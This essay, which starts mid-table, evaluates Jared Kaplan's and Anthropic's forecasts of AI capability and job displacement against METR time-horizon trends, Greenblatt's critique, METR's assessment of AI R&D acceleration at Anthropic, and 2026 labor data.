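| 7 months | mid-2029 | late 2030 |
| 4 months | autumn 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 89 days | around the end of 2026 | summer 2027 |

Kwa and colleagues also arrived at mid-2029 from the long-run trend. The 2024 and 2025 trend gave them a much earlier date, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on seven models. These estimates are sensitive to small choices. METR's change of task set alone cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which brings the 50% date forward by five months.

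Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so the trend in those years may overstate their progress. This can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to about forty in roughly twenty months, which is a doubling about every four months.

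If the task horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the pace Kaplan quoted in June 2025, it would have been between about 11 and 37 hours from spring 2027 to spring 2028, the window in his shorter estimate. Human-level AI could arrive then only if a horizon of a few days was enough or progress sped up. Progress did speed up, and models have already reached the top of that range. But their weakness at judgment suggests that a horizon of a few days on software tasks is not enough.

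### Anthropic's forecast and Greenblatt's objection

In March 2025 Anthropic published a forecast with an earlier date than the one Azhar's producers attributed to Kaplan, and a higher bar than matching people at most cognitive work. In a blog post about its recommendations to the White House science office, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei, who had described the idea in an earlier essay, added that millions of copies of such systems would work on their own on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks.

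In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He noticed that the wording in the recommendations, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", was more cautious than the blog post's. Amodei had been more cautious still in his essay, writing that it might take much longer. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, who expected it so soon. He assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own estimate at about 6%.

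His main argument was that the forecast required progress far above trend. Working back from March 2027, he reckoned that AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take humans many months by September 2026, and almost fully automate research engineering by December. On METR's trend, AI would be able to complete tasks of about 16 hours with 50% success by the end of 2026, and tasks of 3 hours with 80% success. He guessed that horizons on real tasks inside an AI company were only half as long as METR's figure would suggest, or about 8 hours at 50% success.

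He also doubted that AI could close the gap by speeding up its own development. Making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because engineering is just one input. After fully automating engineering, AI might need another one to four years before it could do everything in Anthropic's definition.

He conceded that the trend was recent. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had already noted that the doubling time had dropped from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025. The reported horizon of a working week is two and a half times what he extrapolated for the end of 2026, so he was too cautious about the benchmark. That horizon is still far below what he thought Anthropic's date required. Three months of work is about 500 hours, which by his conversion needs a METR horizon of about 1,000 hours, or 25 times a working week.

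Part of Anthropic's description has come true on schedule, since AI now proves previously unproven theorems. Under Greenblatt's broader test, the forecast would be clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI was obviously unable to automate AI research, remote scientific work or the great majority of remote white-collar jobs.

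## Most white-collar work in two to three years: the forecast and the evidence since

In December 2025 Kaplan told the Guardian that AI would be able to do "most white-collar work" in two to three years, Landymore reports in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*. Two to three years from the interview is December 2027 to December 2028.

Kaplan separately said that people would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, whether to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. He called this "an extremely high-stakes decision", because once people are no longer involved in the process, they may not know what the AIs are doing. This forecast is connected to the one about white-collar work, since much of the work at an AI company is white-collar.

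Landymore reported no probability for either forecast. Kaplan conceded that progress might stall and that today's AI might be the best there will ever be, though he and his colleagues didn't expect that. Landymore was more doubtful, noting that some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, don't think language models can become the systems Kaplan worries about, and that warnings of doom also work as advertising.

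### Able to do most of the work

Kaplan's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and "most" white-collar work could be measured in hours or in whole jobs. If every office job consisted of ten equal tasks and AI could do six of them in each job, it could do most of the work measured in hours but no job on its own. If AI could instead do all ten tasks in four jobs out of ten and none in the others, it couldn't do most of the work, but employers could manage without four workers in ten. James Manyika of Google makes the related point that a task is much easier to automate than a job, in a series of interviews on AI and jobs summarized in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*.

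Landymore wrote that Kaplan seemed to agree with Amodei about jobs, but the quoted forecast doesn't show that. Amodei's forecast was about job losses, and either forecast could come true without the other. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar...*.

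| Forecast | Made | What it concerns | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan: AI able to do most white-collar work | December 2025 | capability | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| Kaplan: decision on AI training its successors | December 2025 | a choice by people | 2027 to 2030 |
| Kaplan: 50% chance that AI mostly replaces theoretical physicists | January 2026 | capability and displacement | January 2028 to January 2029 |
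| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2025 | displacement | May 2026 to May 2030 |

### Replacing the physicists

Kaplan's physics forecast is that AI will both write papers as good as Edward Witten's with little help and mostly replace the people who write such papers now. In the same interview, he told Wolchover that physicists' plans for ten years ahead were "kind of irrelevant" because by then AI would be building the particle colliders.

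Matt von Hippel, who writes 4gravitons, granted the claim about papers but asked how AI would replace physicists. He noted that AIs can't apply for grants and that nobody can fire Witten, who is retired and still writes papers. He found it more plausible that physicists might hand most of their own work to AI. He also suggested that rich enthusiasts might fund so many AI-written papers that physicists would run out of things they wanted to do, though these papers would cluster around topics the donors had heard of.

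The length of academic careers supports his view. If a permanent post lasts 30 years, a university that stops hiring for three years loses only about a tenth of its permanent staff. The people at risk within Kaplan's two to three years are students and postdoctoral researchers, who need a new post every few years.

Von Hippel also argued that cuts might come long before AI reached Witten's level. Groups that already want to cut funding can commission a report concluding that AI makes the posts unnecessary, and the report doesn't have to be right.

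### Capability after one year

The strongest evidence for Kaplan's forecast comes from mathematics. In September 2026, von Hippel wrote that the month's results, including an AI solution to one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, had probably changed many people's minds. He still found such results hard to interpret, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. He trusted a long calculation more as a test, and Claude passed that test with its nine-loop result.

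Models can solve such problems without being able to do most office work, because AI doesn't master work in the order people find it difficult. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check in the same way whether a report answers the question a client should have asked. The proofs are therefore good evidence about work with checkable results but weaker evidence about other work.

Two tests of paid work gave very different results around the time of Kaplan's interview. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. In December 2025, the company reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in about 71% of comparisons. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and data analysis. In October 2025,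 the best agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects.

Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and a model gets credit for each task it does well. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index fails if one important part is unusable. Both scores are a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores mainly show how capable AI was when Kaplan made his forecast. How close it was to his claim depends on the definition of "work". AI was already close by GDPval's standard, but had made very little progress toward it by the Remote Labor Index's.

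### AI research as white-collar work

AI research is a useful test case for automating white-collar work, because AI companies want to automate it, understand it well and can use their best models for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how far one company has automated its research. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

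Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. As a rough illustration, if AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic's pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

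The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of the conclusion.

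The pace had doubled, but AI was not yet doing the researchers' job. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year.

A model can save researchers a lot of time without being autonomous, by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the direction. This supports Kaplan's forecast if "most work" means most hours, but much less so if it means doing the whole job.

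Kaplan's other date, for the decision about self-improvement, may be closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research. The decision looks more like a series of choices about how much people stay involved.

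### What Kaplan thinks drives progress now

Pachocki had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, the measure Kaplan was known for studying, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argued that loss misses too much to serve as the main limit.

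His evidence included Anthropic's own model losses, which 凤凰网 lists. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

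An estimate from outside the companies supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared the capability of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, that predict text equally well. Scores among these models still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

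Kaplan's view of compute has changed more. In 2024 he told the string theorists that scaling up had replaced complicated algorithms. He now writes that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and a co-author of the 2020 paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer operations than that, often far fewer. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from Kaplan's 2024 figure of 10^25, they would have reached 1.6 × 10^26 by 2026.

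He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the change weakens the link between his early work and his forecasts. The 2020 scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more parameters, data or compute, but not how quickly researchers, with or without AI, will find better algorithms. If algorithms now matter most, the forecast for 2027 and 2028 depends on research continuing to go well, and nobody has a similarly precise formula for predicting that.

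He now expects one curve to explain less. This isn't a complete reversal, since the 2020 paper already warned that smooth changes in loss could hide large changes in ability.

In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released. An AI company might therefore have a model that can do most white-collar work some time before any customer can use it, which also makes it unclear when Kaplan's forecast would count as having come true.

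### What has happened to jobs

The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. In a July 2026 essay, which Lichtenberg summarizes, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, noted that hiring of young people for the jobs most exposed to AI had softened over the past year. This fits Stanford research that treats such workers as "canaries in the coal mine", the first to feel a wider change.

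McCrory also pointed out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower job growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support representatives. That is a forecast, so it doesn't show what AI has already done.

McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market as a whole. He cited an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June and found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

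Weaker hiring of young workers and steady unemployment conflict less than they seem to, because US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in these statistics, so comparing unemployment between occupations can miss the people whom employers have stopped hiring.

Amodei's emphasis shifted back and forth in 2026. In January he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he sounded more hopeful, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He cited the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. By June he was again warning that lasting job losses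 might be intrinsic to the technology.

Whether tenfold productivity saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI costs almost nothing, the price of a service falls by 90%, and demand follows the formula

Q = k · P^−e

where Q is the amount sold, P the price, k a constant and e the elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond. Sales grow by a factor of 10^e and each unit needs a tenth of the labor, so employment changes by a factor of 10^(e−1). With an elasticity of 1, it stays the same. At 0.5, about two thirds of the jobs disappear, and at 1.5 the number of jobs triples. AI's capability is identical in all three cases.

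That is the main reason weak job losses don't refute a forecast about capability. Timing also matters, because Kaplan's window doesn't start until December 2027 and companies may need years to reorganize around a technology that already works. Amodei himself warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so new demand may come too late for the first people AI displaces.

Employment data can still provide some evidence about what AI can do. If AI could already do most office work cheaply and reliably, at least some companies would be replacing staff on a large scale, and there is little sign of that in McCrory's data. He also observes that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's job database, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. These observations are more telling than the unemployment rate, but they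 describe AI in 2026 and don't rule out that it could do most office work by 2028.

Large job losses wouldn't prove Kaplan right either. Employers can cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work, and Landymore mentions several that replaced workers with AI agents and then hired them back when the agents failed.
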